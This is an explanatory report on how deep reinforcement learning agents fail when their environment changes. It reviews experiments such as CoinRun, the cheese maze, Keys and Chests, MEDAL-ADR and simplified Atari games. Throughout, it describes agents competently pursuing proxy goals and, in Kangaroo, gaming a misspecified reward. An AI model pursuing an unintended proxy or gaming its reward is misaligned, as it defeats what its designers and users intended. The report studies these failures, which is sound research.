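# How deep RL agents fail off-distribution: breaking down or competently pursuing a proxy

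## What are the two ways an agent can fail when its environment changes?

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and changes so that actions that earned more reward become more likely. In deep RL, the agent is a neural network. Such agents have learned to play video games and to steer bodies through simulated worlds. When their environment differs from the one they trained in, they often fail in one of two ways. They either stop acting sensibly or keep their skills but use them to pursue the wrong goal.

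MEDAL-ADR, an agent that a DeepMind team presented in *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), shows both failures. It moves through a simulated 3D landscape with bumpy ground, obstacles and coloured spheres. Its task is to enter the spheres in a particular repeating order, which the simulation picks at random and does not reveal. Each correct sphere earns +1 and each wrong one −1, except that the first sphere always earns +1. With five spheres, a blind guess at the order succeeds one time in twelve. During training, the agent was often accompanied by a scripted partner, the expert, which the programmers had given the correct order. The easiest way to find the order is to follow the expert, and the trained agent does this. When the expert disappears halfway through, the agent continues the circuit from memory.

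Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, then changed the agent's surroundings. In one test they flipped its observations vertically, and the agent got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. In another they left its observations unchanged but replaced the expert with an "anti-expert", a bot that always goes to a wrong sphere next. The agent followed the bot, getting past obstacles as well as before but collecting one penalty after another.

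The flipped view is an illustration, with no reported rate. Shah and colleagues did measure how the agent scored with different partners. They ran each pairing on 100 random seeds, in worlds 32 metres square with five spheres, and the agent scored far worse than a random policy when paired with the anti-expert. Doing nothing or moving at random usually ends with a score of 0 or 1. Following the anti-expert is worse because every sphere on its route after the first loses the agent a point. An agent that follows it through ten spheres scores 1 − 9 = −8, and the score keeps falling for as long as the run lasts. The group's video page, also called *Goal Misgeneralization*, shows randomly picked runs of the agent trailing the anti-expert, whereas it labels the main clips of some other agents as cherry-picked.

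The agent keeps following even though its inputs contain its own past rewards, including the penalties. This is less strange than it sounds because of how such agents learn.

### How the agents learn

A policy is a function from observations to actions. Here it is a neural network, and training adjusts the network's numerical weights to increase the total reward the policy can expect over an episode, which is one run of the task from start to finish. Later rewards usually count slightly less. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) describe their experiments in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* as the first on the subject. They discounted rewards by a factor of 0.999 per step, so a reward 100 steps away counted for about 90% as much as an immediate one.

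Their agents learned by a policy-gradient method. The agent plays for a while, and the algorithm then makes each action more or less likely according to whether things went better or worse than expected afterwards. In symbols, it moves the weights θ in the direction

A(s, a) · ∇ log π(a | s),

where π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gives to action a in situation s, and A(s, a), the advantage, is how much better the outcome was than expected. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the version that Langosco and colleagues used, adds a brake. Once an action's probability has moved by a set proportion from where it stood when the agent gathered the data (20% in their settings), pushing it further in that direction brings no additional gain.

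The "expected" part comes from the critic, a second output of the network that estimates how much reward is still to come. The other output, the actor, chooses actions. In PPO the critic guides learning but has no part in choosing actions, so the two can disagree. MEDAL-ADR was trained with a different algorithm, maximum a posteriori policy optimisation, which also has a policy output and a value output, so whatever went wrong with it is not specific to PPO.

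Reward, then, changes an agent's weights during training. Researchers normally freeze the weights before testing an agent off-distribution (in situations that differ systematically from the training ones), a protocol they call zero-shot, so penalties during the test have no lasting effect on the network. MEDAL-ADR takes its past reward as an input and has a memory that persists through an episode, so it could in principle respond to a string of penalties by leaving its partner and trying other orders, as Shah and colleagues would have wanted. But a frozen network responds to its inputs in the way training shaped it to. No partner in training ever took a wrong route, so training did not favor policies that leave a partner after a run of bad spheres, since they would have earned about as much as policies that never leave.

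Much of the work on this subject uses Procgen, a suite of arcade-style games in which a program generates each level with a different layout, obstacles and enemies. Langosco and colleagues trained most of their agents on 100,000 such levels. A new level from the same generator is still on-distribution, even though the agent has never seen it. To go off-distribution, experimenters have to change something that stayed fixed throughout training, such as the position of a coin that was always at the end of the level. Agents trained on too little variety tend to memorise simple sequences of actions, which fail as soon as anything moves. Training on varied levels teaches agents more general skills, which they can then use to pursue the wrong goal.

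### Breakdown and proxy pursuit

When its environment changes, an agent can break down, meaning that it loses its competence and gets stuck, dies or acts without direction. This happened with the flipped view. The agent can also stay competent but pursue a proxy, which is something that accompanied reward in training but is not what the reward was for. For MEDAL-ADR, the proxy is the partner's path. The papers call breakdown "capability generalization failure" and proxy pursuit "goal misgeneralization".

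The intended objective is what the training reward was meant to encourage, here visiting the spheres in the correct order. The behavioural objective is the one that best describes what the agent does in the new setting, here following the partner. As long as the partner is a real expert, both objectives require the same actions, so we can't tell them apart by watching the agent. The anti-expert creates a distinguishing situation, one in which the two objectives require different actions.

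A behavioural objective describes how an agent behaves. Shah and colleagues state that their definition requires neither an internal representation of a goal nor a "desire" to pursue it.

Langosco and colleagues argue that pursuing a proxy may be more dangerous than breaking down, because a capable agent can use its abilities to reach arbitrarily bad situations, whereas an agent that has broken down risks only accidents of incompetence. The sphere scores fit that argument, but they also partly reflect the rules of the game, which doesn't penalize standing still. Breakdown would look much worse in a driving agent that froze on a motorway.

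MEDAL-ADR illustrates this failure well, and nobody built it for that purpose. Shah and colleagues count it as an example found "in the wild", and *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* had already reported that the agent keeps following a bot that starts going wrong midway, and that it repeats a wrong route from memory after the bot has left. It is slightly awkward as evidence, though, because its developers were trying to produce a follower. They added a training loss for predicting where the partner is, measured how far the agent's score depended on the expert, and adjusted the difficulty of the tasks during training to keep that dependence high.

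In a simpler run without the difficulty adjustment, on flat ground with four spheres, the agent first followed the bot, then learned to work out the order itself by testing hypotheses. So the better policy was learnable, at least in the easy version, but the difficulty adjustment kept training from reaching it. The finished MEDAL-ADR agent cannot solve the task without a bot. It may not have been able to find the right order even if it had stopped following the anti-expert, so its failure there may partly reflect a lack of skill. Shah and colleagues credit it with being able to navigate the environment and imitate another agent, but do not list exploration among its capabilities.

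### Why a correct reward leaves the goal open

In the sphere task, the agent learned the wrong objective even though the reward function was correct and gave it no reward just for following.

Training tests a policy only in the situations that occur during training. If two settings of the network's weights produce policies that both score well in those situations but act differently elsewhere, the reward does not distinguish between them. According to Shah and colleagues, which policy training produces depends on the model's inductive biases (the kinds of solution it tends towards) and on random effects such as its starting weights.

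One worked example uses no neural network and is small enough to check by hand. An assistant learns Alice's taste in flights from two of her past choices. It scores each flight by a weighted sum of three features (price, number of stops, and whether any of it is at night) and searches for weights that reproduce her choices. Her true weights are −1, −5 and −3, meaning she dislikes all three, especially stops. Both times, she chose the only non-stop flight, which was at night, over one-stop alternatives. Her true weights reproduce those choices, but so do the weights +1, −5 and +2, which describe somebody who likes paying more and flying at night.

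If the assistant must now choose between two non-stop flights, one by day at a price of 4 and one by night at a price of 8, Alice's own weights score them −4 and −11, while the other weights score them 4 and 10. An assistant that happened to learn the other weights would therefore book the night flight, which Alice likes less. Her feedback was correct, but it never included a choice where the two sets of weights would prefer different flights.

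A large network that learns from millions of frames has far more capacity for this than an assistant with three numbers. Still, the argument shows only that proxy pursuit can happen, not how likely it is. Shah and colleagues acknowledge this. They say that the policy training produces depends on inductive biases and has to be determined by experiment.

### Two neighbouring ideas, and the names

People often confuse proxy pursuit with specification gaming, in which an agent scores well on a reward that was itself badly specified. The DeepMind team rewarded its agent for visiting correct spheres, and trailing the anti-expert scores terribly by that measure. Had the team rewarded the agent for staying close to its partner instead, the same behavior would have been specification gaming, with a high score and a useless result. Langosco and colleagues make the same distinction: a specification-gaming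 agent does well on the reward as written, while a proxy-pursuing agent does poorly on it. *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022), the DeepMind team's plain-language account, also treats the correct specification as the crucial difference.

The distinction is less clear than that suggests. DeepMind (2020), in a post on specification gaming, used "task specification" broadly enough to cover the choice of training environment and any auxiliary rewards. By that definition, training only with reliable partners is arguably a specification error, which would put MEDAL-ADR in both categories. A narrower definition that covers only the reward is more practical because the fixes differ. A bad reward has to be rewritten, but when a good reward is consistent with several objectives, the agent needs training situations that distinguish between them.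 For MEDAL-ADR, the suggested remedy was a wider range of partner bots.

Mesa-optimization, a term from *Risks from Learned Optimization* (Evan Hubinger and colleagues, 2019), means that a learned network internally runs a search for ways to achieve some objective. An agent can pursue a proxy without such a search. For example, a policy that just reduces its distance to its partner and steers around obstacles would still follow an anti-expert competently.

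The two main papers differ slightly on how mesa-optimization relates to goal misgeneralization. Shah and colleagues treat mesa-optimization as one type of goal misgeneralization. Langosco and colleagues treat the two as distinct, since a network could run an internal search for exactly the objective its designers intended, and they add that their experiments do not demonstrate mesa-optimization. The second view seems better, because a network can have the right or wrong objective whether or not it runs an internal search.

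The distinction between breakdown and proxy pursuit predates the experiments. According to Langosco and colleagues, informal discussion of related worries goes back at least to 2016, and *Risks from Learned Optimization* and a 2019 forum post by Mikulik, "2D robustness", were perhaps the first to separate the two failures explicitly. Mikulik's title refers to two dimensions of robustness, since an agent's capabilities can be robust while its objective is fragile. In 2020, Hubinger used the name "objective robustness failure" for what this report calls proxy pursuit, and so did an early public version of the paper by Langosco and colleagues. They later switched to "goal misgeneralization", which Rohin Shah had proposed, to avoid confusion with badly specified rewards and to avoid having two names for the same phenomenon in the field.

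## What happened when the coin and the cheese were moved?

Langosco and colleagues set out to produce proxy pursuit. They released their first results in 2021 and published the final paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2022. They created distinguishing situations by moving a coin in the game CoinRun and a piece of cheese in a maze, and by changing how many of each object the agent would find in a third game, Keys and Chests.

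The agents all used the same kind of network, based on the one in IMPALA, a 2018 DeepMind system. The network's convolutional layers run the same small filters over every part of the game image, so a filter that responds to a coin in one place can respond to it in another. Langosco and colleagues left out IMPALA's recurrent part, which would have served as a memory, and showed the network only one frame at a time. The agent therefore picks each action from the current frame alone and has no record of a coin that has scrolled out of view.

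Training lasted 200 million steps, an average of 2,000 for each of the 100,000 levels, and took about 30 hours on one graphics processor. Langosco and colleagues then froze the agents' weights and tested the agents on the altered games.

### The coin

In CoinRun, a platform game, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which gives 10 points and ends the episode. Nothing else affects the score, so an agent that dies scores 0. In training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. For the test, Langosco and colleagues put it at a random reachable spot.

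In training, the agent learned to get to the coin reliably. When the coin was moved, the agent ran to the end of the level, still dodging enemies and clearing obstacles, and often went straight past the coin. Agents trained from different random seeds did the same. Langosco and colleagues describe the behavioural objective as "move right". "Go to the wall" would fit these runs equally well, so they needed a separate test, with a wall that the agent could pass through, to find evidence favoring "move right".

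Langosco and colleagues counted two kinds of failure. A run was a breakdown if the agent died or got stuck, reaching neither the coin nor the end of the level, and proxy pursuit if the agent missed the coin but reached the end. They counted breakdowns in the training environment, where the coin was usually at the end, and proxy pursuit on levels where they had moved the coin, so we can't treat the two rates as shares of one total. The breakdown rate measures how well the agent plays ordinary CoinRun, and we can't tell from it how often agents died or got stuck once the coin had moved. Moving the coin leaves the enemies and obstacles where they were, so there is no obvious reason for the agent to die more often, but we can't confirm that from these counts.

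### How many coins would a blind agent hit?

The proxy-pursuit rate is also hard to interpret by itself, because an agent that is only crossing the level will still bump into the coin in some runs. An agent that collects the coin in half its runs might be seeking it clumsily, or it might just be running right.

Langosco and colleagues worked out how often an agent would hit an "invisible coin", which is how often a policy that pursues only the proxy would get the coin by accident. Their trained agent missed the coin less often than this baseline, even when the coin had been at the end of every training level. So their remark that the agent "generally ignores the coin completely" is slightly too strong.

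A weak pull towards the coin would explain the gap. The way deaths are counted could also explain some of it. A run in which the agent dies before reaching the end counts neither as a hit nor as proxy pursuit, so deaths lower the proxy-pursuit rate without the agent collecting more coins. Langosco and colleagues do not say whether their baseline treats deaths the same way. If it doesn't, some of the gap comes from this difference in counting.

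Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a cleaner comparison, testing the same trained agent with the coin visible and with it invisible. The agent earned nearly identical rewards in both cases, which suggests it got coins by happening to run into them.

Shah and colleagues trained their agents with V-MPO, which is related to the algorithm used for MEDAL-ADR, instead of PPO. Unlike the original agents, theirs had a memory, and they trained on just under 100 million levels, a thousand times as many. They still failed in the same way. The extra levels presumably didn't help because the coin was in the same place in every one. Moving the coin in some training levels does help a great deal. Each result averages ten training runs. From each run, the researchers took the version of the network that had scored best during training and tested it on 1,000 episodes.

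The two groups placed the coin differently. Shah and colleagues chose how far along the level to put it, in steps of 10% of the level's length, and then dropped it until it landed on something solid. Langosco and colleagues chose any reachable location. The number of accidental hits depends on such details, so the coin rates in the two papers are not directly comparable. The comparison with an invisible coin is more reliable because it was made within one setup.

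### A retest on 50,000 levels

In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained a standard agent for as many steps and on as many levels as the original, then tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin moved. It got the coin in 59.13% of them. Someone who saw only that number might conclude that the agent mostly does what it should.

They also ran a scripted baseline that takes no input from the screen and picks at random between moving right, jumping right and moving right while pressing down. It got the coin in 55.50% of levels. The trained agent's advantage is 3.63 percentage points, or about 1,800 levels out of 50,000.

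That advantage is real for this agent. With 50,000 levels for each, the random choice of levels would typically change the difference by only about 0.3 points. But Armstrong and colleagues report on only one standard agent, and another training run could give a result a few points higher or lower.

The source of the 3.63 points is less clear. Armstrong and colleagues think it plausible that they come from the agent's skill at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends, which lets it get further through the levels than the script does. When they looked at how the agent played, they found that it kept moving right, past the coin. In one level it jumps up and down against the right-hand wall indefinitely while the coin is in plain view behind it. They don't count how often this happens, though, so the explanation rests on examples.

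The script hits more than half the coins simply because of how the levels are laid out. If the agent hits more coins than the script, we can't tell whether it has a weak interest in coins or just survives better, because the script lacks both the agent's skills and its eyesight. The script's result isn't a strict lower limit either, because its random jumps take it along a different route from the agent's, and a skilled agent with no interest in coins could in principle hit fewer.

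Making the coin invisible avoids this problem. The same agent plays with the same skills, so any difference in score must come from seeing the coin. A smaller weakness is that every training level had a visible coin at its end, so a level without one also differs from what the agent trained on. We also can't tell from either baseline what the agent is pursuing instead. A policy that seeks the end of the level and one that wanders competently might both collect coins no more often than an agent that can't see them. To tell these policies apart, we have to look at where the agent goes.

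Armstrong and colleagues report a score quite different from the original one. They asked one of the 2022 paper's authors, who confirmed that the two groups had used different baselines and called the new scoring method reasonable. The 2022 result and the 59.13% should therefore not be averaged or read as a trend.

Armstrong and colleagues also had a commercial interest in the result. Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman, the first and last authors, worked at Aligned AI Limited, and the paper presents a proprietary algorithm called ACE as a solution to the problem. The ACE agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels after it trained further on moved-coin levels without their rewards and a human gave it one hint about which of two goals was right.

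The paper describes this as a more than four-fold improvement because ACE beat the script by 16.20 points and the standard agent beat it by 3.63. ACE collected 21% more coins than the standard agent. If the script had scored two points higher, the same two agents would have produced an almost nine-fold improvement. The ratio therefore depends heavily on the choice of script, and it grows as the standard agent's margin over the script shrinks.

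I would not discount the 59.13% much for this. The stronger reason to trust it is that the recipe for the standard agent is public, so anyone with a graphics processor can check it. The ACE result is harder to check because the algorithm is secret.

### Does the network register the coin at all?

In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) trained another PPO agent on ordinary CoinRun and ran it on 1,000 random seeds with the coin moved. It too headed for the right-hand end. They wanted to know whether such an agent could ask an expert for help when it was unsure. The expert was a second agent trained on moved coins.

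Trinh and colleagues first measured the agent's uncertainty from the probabilities it gave to its possible actions. The agent was rarely unsure when it met a coin in the middle of a level, although this had never happened in training. It was most often unsure at the far right wall. They suggest that it may have realized there that no coin was coming. A simpler explanation is that training episodes ended at that spot, so the network had never learned what to do next. This would also fit the agent that Armstrong and colleagues saw jumping against the wall. If so, an agent can show both failures in a single run, first competently reaching the proxy and then breaking down because it never learned what to do after that.

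Trinh and colleagues then trained two helper programs to decide when the expert should take over. Both trained on levels where the coin had been moved, so using the coin's position would have helped them if they could detect it. The helper that received the game image called the expert on 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and on 0% when it was absent.

The other helper received only the original agent's internal features from the network's second-to-last layer. It called the expert on 6.1% of steps when the coin was present and 13.4% when it was absent. It tended to call near ledges, where many of the coins lay. This worked very well, even though the calls didn't seem to depend on the coin.

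Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's internal state probably does not represent the coin. The experiment makes that plausible but doesn't establish it. A helper that does well using ledges has little need for information about the coin, so the features could contain a faint representation of the coin that the helper doesn't use. Training a classifier to read the coin's position from the features would be a more direct test. Still, the result agrees with the invisible-coin comparison by Shah and colleagues, and together the two results are compatible with at most a weak pull towards the coin.

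### The cheese

In Procgen's Maze game, the agent is a mouse and the reward is a piece of cheese. Each level is a new maze, normally with the cheese at a random spot. Langosco and colleagues, following an idea of Evan Hubinger's, trained a mouse on mazes where the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When they tested it on mazes with the cheese at random spots, it went to the upper right corner.

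The mouse could not have reached the corner with a fixed sequence of moves, since the walls differ from maze to maze. It had learned to find its way through mazes it had never seen, and it kept that skill when the cheese moved. The corner is also a harder proxy to pursue than "move right" in CoinRun, because the route can lead left or down for a while.

Accidental hits matter here too. The maze generator uses Kruskal's algorithm, which leaves exactly one route between any two squares. If the cheese lies on the mouse's route to the corner, the mouse has to run through it, and if it lies one square down a side passage, the mouse can miss it. Langosco and colleagues did not work out an invisible-cheese baseline for the maze as they did for CoinRun, so the result shows a clear pattern of behavior without a rate that one could compare with chance. (They also ran a maze with a line and a gem, which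 concerns the choice between two visible features.)

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, rebuilt the corner test from scratch. Their maze is a 13-by-13 grid with randomly placed walls, and the cheese sits in the top left corner during training. Instead of a picture, the network receives a simplified map of the whole maze, with separate layers for the walls, the mouse and the cheese. The network therefore does not have to pick out the cheese from the colors and textures of a game image, a difficulty that could have contributed to the original agents' failures.

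The failure happened again under ordinary training. Agents did badly when the cheese was outside the corner, whether they had trained with it only in the corner or had also seen it elsewhere in a small share of levels.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also checked that the low scores did not come from breakdown. They first confirmed that the agents still did well on levels with the cheese in the corner. Then they rescored the agents' play on the moved-cheese levels, giving a point for reaching the corner instead of the cheese, and the agents did well. The agents had never received a reward for reaching the corner itself, so a high corner score with a low cheese score is good evidence of proxy pursuit. An agent that got stuck or wandered about would have scored badly on both.

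Some of the mouse's misses are unavoidable, because the random walls completely block off the cheese in about 7% of the moved-cheese levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore use agents trained only on moved cheese to show how high a score to expect.

### The keys

Keys and Chests, an idea of Matthew Barnett's, is a maze containing keys and chests. When the agent touches a key, it adds the key to its inventory. When it touches a chest while holding a key, the chest opens, the key disappears and the agent earns a reward. Keys earn nothing by themselves.

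Langosco and colleagues trained the agent in mazes with twice as many chests as keys and tested it in mazes with twice as many keys as chests. In the test, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them. Its reward was much lower than in training. The researchers describe the agent's behavioural objective as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests.

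Collecting keys is a different kind of proxy from going to the coin's or the cheese's usual position. Reaching the end of a CoinRun level has no effect on the reward, but the coin was always there in training, so the agent could not reach one without the other. Keys do help the agent earn reward, because it needs one to open a chest. But collecting them was an imperfect proxy even in training. The reward comes only when a chest opens, which may be long after the agent picked up the key, and an agent that only collected keys would have earned nothing.

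Keys could still acquire value through the way these agents learn. Every reward in the game comes after the agent has picked up a key. The critic can therefore learn to predict more reward whenever the agent holds one, and training then reinforces picking keys up. This works in training, where there are more chests than keys, because almost any key the agent finds will open something. In the test mazes, half the keys have no chest to open, but the network is frozen, so it still responds to keys as it did in training.

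Collecting useless keys costs the agent less than one might think, at least until it runs out of time. In the version that Abdel Sadek and colleagues later built, an agent that opens chests at steps s₁, s₂ and s₃ earns

0.999^(s₁ − 1) + 0.999^(s₂ − 1) + 0.999^(s₃ − 1),

and the episode stops after 128 steps. Suppose an efficient agent opens the three chests at steps 20, 40 and 60. If a detour for extra keys delays each of them by 60 steps, the agent loses about 6% of its return. If the detour takes 80 steps, the third chest comes too late and the loss jumps to about 38%. An agent can therefore collect far too many keys and still score well, provided that it gets round to the chests.

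The game displays collected keys in the top right corner of the screen, and the original agent occasionally spent the rest of the episode trying to reach them. Langosco and colleagues include this behavior in their account of the proxy, and it does suggest that the sight of a key attracts the agent. But the agent already had those keys and could not collect them again, so the behavior did not achieve even the proxy goal. It looks more like breakdown, caused by a full inventory that the agent would seldom have seen in training, when keys were scarce.

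The version by Abdel Sadek and colleagues changes the proportions more, from 3 keys and 10 chests in training to 10 keys and 3 chests in the test. They trained these agents for 400 million steps, twice as many as for the mouse in the corner maze. Ordinary training again produced agents that put too much weight on keys.

The researchers found it difficult to define the proxy exactly because the best strategy also involves collecting some keys. A short detour for a second key can be worthwhile if it makes the next chest quicker to open. They therefore recorded the average number of keys the agents carried instead of scoring the agents on a proxy reward. An agent can open at most three chests in these test mazes, so one that carries more than three keys has taken some it cannot use.

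The opposite change also lowered scores. Agents trained only in mazes with many keys and few chests did worse in mazes with few keys and many chests. An unfamiliar ratio can evidently lower the score in either direction, so it may account for some of the reward that the key collectors lost. The number of keys they carried is therefore better evidence that they were pursuing the proxy than their low scores are.

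## When do agents simply break down?

The mouse that ran to the empty corner could still find its way through a maze, but many agents lose their skill altogether when their surroundings change, even when the change makes the task easier. In the largest recent test, *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) simplified Atari video games that agents had already learned to play, and most of the agents scored far worse.

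Earlier tests had often made games harder. A lower score in such a test is little evidence that an agent lacks the right skills, since people also score lower in harder games. Blüml and colleagues reasoned that a player with the right skills should do at least as well in an easier game, so they looked for changes that people would handle easily.

### How to make an Atari game easier

The source code of the Atari games is proprietary, so researchers can't rewrite the rules directly. *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) introduces a tool that overwrites a game's working memory while it runs. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a busy road, one block of memory cells holds the colors of the cars and another controls their movement. Setting the color cells to zero turns every car black. Other edits stop the cars, remove enemies or swap one maze for another.

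Pong, in which the player and a computer-controlled opponent each move a paddle up and down to return a ball, took more work. The game stores the opponent's height in two cells, but it overwrites any change to one of them at the next step, so only changing the other moves the paddle. The tool also checks which way the ball is travelling. While the ball heads for the agent, the tool keeps the opponent still by repeatedly restoring the height the opponent had when it hit the ball. Once the agent returns the ball, the opponent moves normally again.

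Blüml and colleagues tested agents on 17 games, making one to four changes to each. They report a total of 30 changes but list 32. The main agents learned from pixels using six algorithms, including PPO, DQN, and IMPALA, the DeepMind system whose network the coin agents used. These agents had trained only on the original games, for 200 million frames, and their weights stayed frozen during the test.

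To compare games with different scoring, the researchers measured how far an agent's lead over random play shrank or grew:

change = [(M′ − R′) − (M − R)] / |M − R|

Here M and M′ are the agent's scores in the original and the altered game, and R and R′ are the scores of a random player. A change of −100% means the agent has become no better than random.

In Pong, random play loses by about 20.6 points whether or not the opponent stops. PPO won by 18 points in the original game but lost by 15 when the opponent stopped, so its lead over random play fell by 85%, from 38.6 points to 5.6. IMPALA won the original game by only 9 points but still won the altered one by 6, so its lead over random play fell by 10%.

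### People improved and the agents didn't

For 15 of the games, the researchers also recruited people online. Each person practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15, and then played an altered version for 15. A total of 160 people finished, and the researchers kept 128 after removing those who had stopped playing or had technical trouble. (Elsewhere they give the number as 134.)

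Average human scores rose on 13 of the 15 games. In Freeway with the cars stopped, the average doubled from 17.7 crossings to 35.8. Scores fell slightly in Bank Heist, where the change added police cars, and more clearly in Ms. Pac-Man, where the change replaced the maze.

IMPALA lost more than half of its lead over random play on 10 of the 15 games. The other pixel-based agents lost more overall, though not in every game. In Amidar, for example, a maze game where the change swapped the player's character, a variant of DQN lost about a fifth of its lead, while IMPALA lost five sixths.

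IMPALA's relative success doesn't have a clear explanation. Blüml and colleagues attribute it to the architecture in one place and to the way IMPALA learns in another. They also describe the PPO agents' network inconsistently, first as the standard small network and then as an IMPALA-style one. If PPO did have an IMPALA-style network, the network probably doesn't explain the difference.

The comparison between humans and agents is uneven. The human players all played the altered game last, after up to half an hour of practice, and no control group played the original twice. They could also keep learning during the final 15 minutes, and the sample instruction page for Freeway stated that all the cars had stopped. Practice alone could explain small gains, such as the rise in Space Invaders from 238 to 287. It is unlikely to explain the gain in Frostbite, a game of jumping between ice floes,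 where scores rose from 1,373 to 7,540 once the floes stood still in a neat arrangement.

The people were also beginners. In Pong they lost by 15.2 points in the original game and by 12.2 against the opponent that stops, which counts as a 55% improvement. PPO finished less than three points behind them after its collapse. It had gone from far better than a beginner to slightly worse than one, which is a serious loss of skill, but the gap between PPO and the people was somewhat smaller than the percentages suggest.

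Agents that receive objects instead of raw pixels did better. Some get a list of each object's type, position and size, and others get an image that shows only where the objects are. One of these agents, SCoBots, chooses its actions with decision trees and lost less than 30% on 9 of the 15 games. The object-centered agents were mostly unaffected by color changes but still lost heavily in many games where the rules or the movement had changed.

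### Would training on the easier game have helped?

A low score could also mean that the altered game is hard for this kind of learner, even if people find it easy. To check this, Delfosse and colleagues trained additional PPO agents on the altered games in 2024. Training lasted only 10 million frames, and they averaged the results over three runs. At least three people played each game for comparison.

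| Game and change | PPO in the original game | The same agents in the altered game | PPO trained on the altered game | People, original → altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, opponent stops | 16.0 | −12.6 | 18.1 | −13.7 → −12.2 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, new maze | 2,312 | 456 | 2,228 | 4,592 → 6,149 |
| Freeway, cars all one color | 31.4 | 24.6 | 32.7 | 21.7 → 29.3 |
| Frostbite, ice stands still | 313 | 265 | 991 | 4,916 → 29,360 |
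| Kangaroo, no enemies | 1,838 | 0 | 0 | 2,344 → 12,200 |
| Donkey Kong, no barrels | 3,480 | 0 | 0 | 7,320 → 50,000 |

PPO could master Pong against the opponent that stops, so the original agents' failure came from what they had learned in the ordinary game. More training on the ordinary game doesn't seem to fix this, since the 2025 agents had 20 times as much and lost by 15 points instead of 12.6. But in Kangaroo and Donkey Kong, PPO scored nothing even after training on the easier version.

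### Pong and the difference between a cue and a goal

The opponent in Pong moves its paddle up when the ball is above it and down when the ball is below it, so the paddle's height is a good guide to the ball's height. According to Delfosse and colleagues, agents learn to position their own paddle by the opponent's. When the opponent stops moving after its shot, its paddle's height no longer indicates where the ball is going, and the agent misses.

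The evidence for this comes from changing the opponent. The researchers could not have found it by mapping which pixels most affect the agent's choices, because those maps highlight the ball and both paddles, as one would expect if the agent played properly. In an earlier study, some of the same researchers found that hiding the opponent's paddle also leaves agents unable to catch the ball.

It is more useful to distinguish shortcut learning in RL from goal misgeneralization, although Delfosse and colleagues treat them as the same thing and present Pong alongside CoinRun. A shortcut is a cue that a policy uses to choose its actions, while a proxy is an outcome it brings about. The Pong agent relies on the opponent's paddle to get to the ball. When that cue fails, the agent breaks down, because it misses the ball and achieves nothing else that accompanied reward in training. The CoinRun agent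 can still perceive lava and enemies after the coin has moved, and it uses that perception to reach its proxy, the end of the level.

The case that an agent is pursuing a proxy is stronger when the agent uses more varied means to reach it. The MEDAL-ADR agent climbs over bumps and steers around obstacles to stay with its partner, so calling this a goal is informative. The Pong agent's scores are also consistent with competently pursuing a proxy, namely being at the same height as the opponent. But matching a height in Pong takes a single movement up or down, with no obstacles in the way, so calling it a goal adds almost nothing to saying that the agent's paddle responds to the other one.

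Agents also vary in how much they learn the Pong shortcut. IMPALA's score barely dropped, and the winning margins of two PPO variants that received object masks instead of the full image fell from 18 and 19 points to 12.

### Kangaroo and the missing monkeys

In Kangaroo, the player is a mother kangaroo who climbs towards her captive joey while monkeys attack her and throw coconuts. The 2025 test removed the monkeys and coconuts, so she could walk to the joey safely. People's average score rose from 460 to 2,431, but PPO's score fell from 13,525 to 0 and IMPALA's from 6,244 to 0. No pixel-based agent averaged more than 81 in the modified game.

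Blüml and colleagues describe the Kangaroo agents as putting killing enemies ahead of rescuing the joey, and take this as a mismatch between the agents' goals and ours. The game awards points for punching monkeys, so the fighting is specification gaming, although it resembles proxy pursuit. An agent that stays to fight is earning the reward it trained on, and if we would prefer a rescue, the reward is wrong. The remedy that Delfosse and colleagues describe fits this reading, since they give less reward for punching and more for reaching the joey to get a policy closer to the game's original purpose.

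The agent's score of zero in the altered game doesn't show whether it would have preferred punching monkeys to reaching the joey, because there are no monkeys left to punch. It doesn't reach the joey or even the fruit, which is also worth points, so it probably never learned the route. Delfosse and colleagues suggest that the agents had not seen any reward for finishing the level during training, and the PPO agents that trained without enemies also scored 0. The same agent can therefore have a problem with its reward in the original game and lack the ability to score in the altered one.

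Seaquest raises the same difficulty. The player steers a submarine, shoots enemies and rescues divers. When the enemies were removed, the scores of PPO and IMPALA fell to 0, while human scores rose from 2,626 to 12,192, so plenty of points were available without shooting. The agents may have lacked the skill to collect them, or they may have been looking for enemies that weren't there. We can't use a test that removes a possible goal to find out whether an agent was pursuing it.

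### Do the drops show "misaligned" policies?

Blüml and colleagues argue that if people find a change easy, added difficulty can't explain the agent's drop in performance. They conclude that the agent never mastered the skills the game calls for and was choosing the right actions for the wrong reasons. They call such policies "misaligned".

An agent can fail after a change that people find easy even if it had been succeeding for the right reasons. A change that a person hardly notices can still produce a picture unlike anything the network was trained on. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy a wall of bricks, PPO scored 391 in the original game and 413 after the researchers turned all the bricks red. When they turned the ball and the paddle red instead, it scored 4. An agent that rightly relied on the ball and the paddle could still fail this way because it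 no longer recognized them. The PPO agents also received the screen in shades of gray, so the color change altered only the brightness of what they received, and a ball that is obvious to a person may have been faint in the network's input.

In Space Invaders, where the player shoots at descending aliens from behind shields, researchers made an even smaller change by moving the shields three pixels to the right. DQN's score fell from 4,173 to 475, while PPO's fell from 1,406 to 1,158. It is hard to name a wrong goal that would make three pixels matter so much. DQN had presumably tied its actions to exact positions on the screen, a flaw in how it plays that has little to do with its goal.

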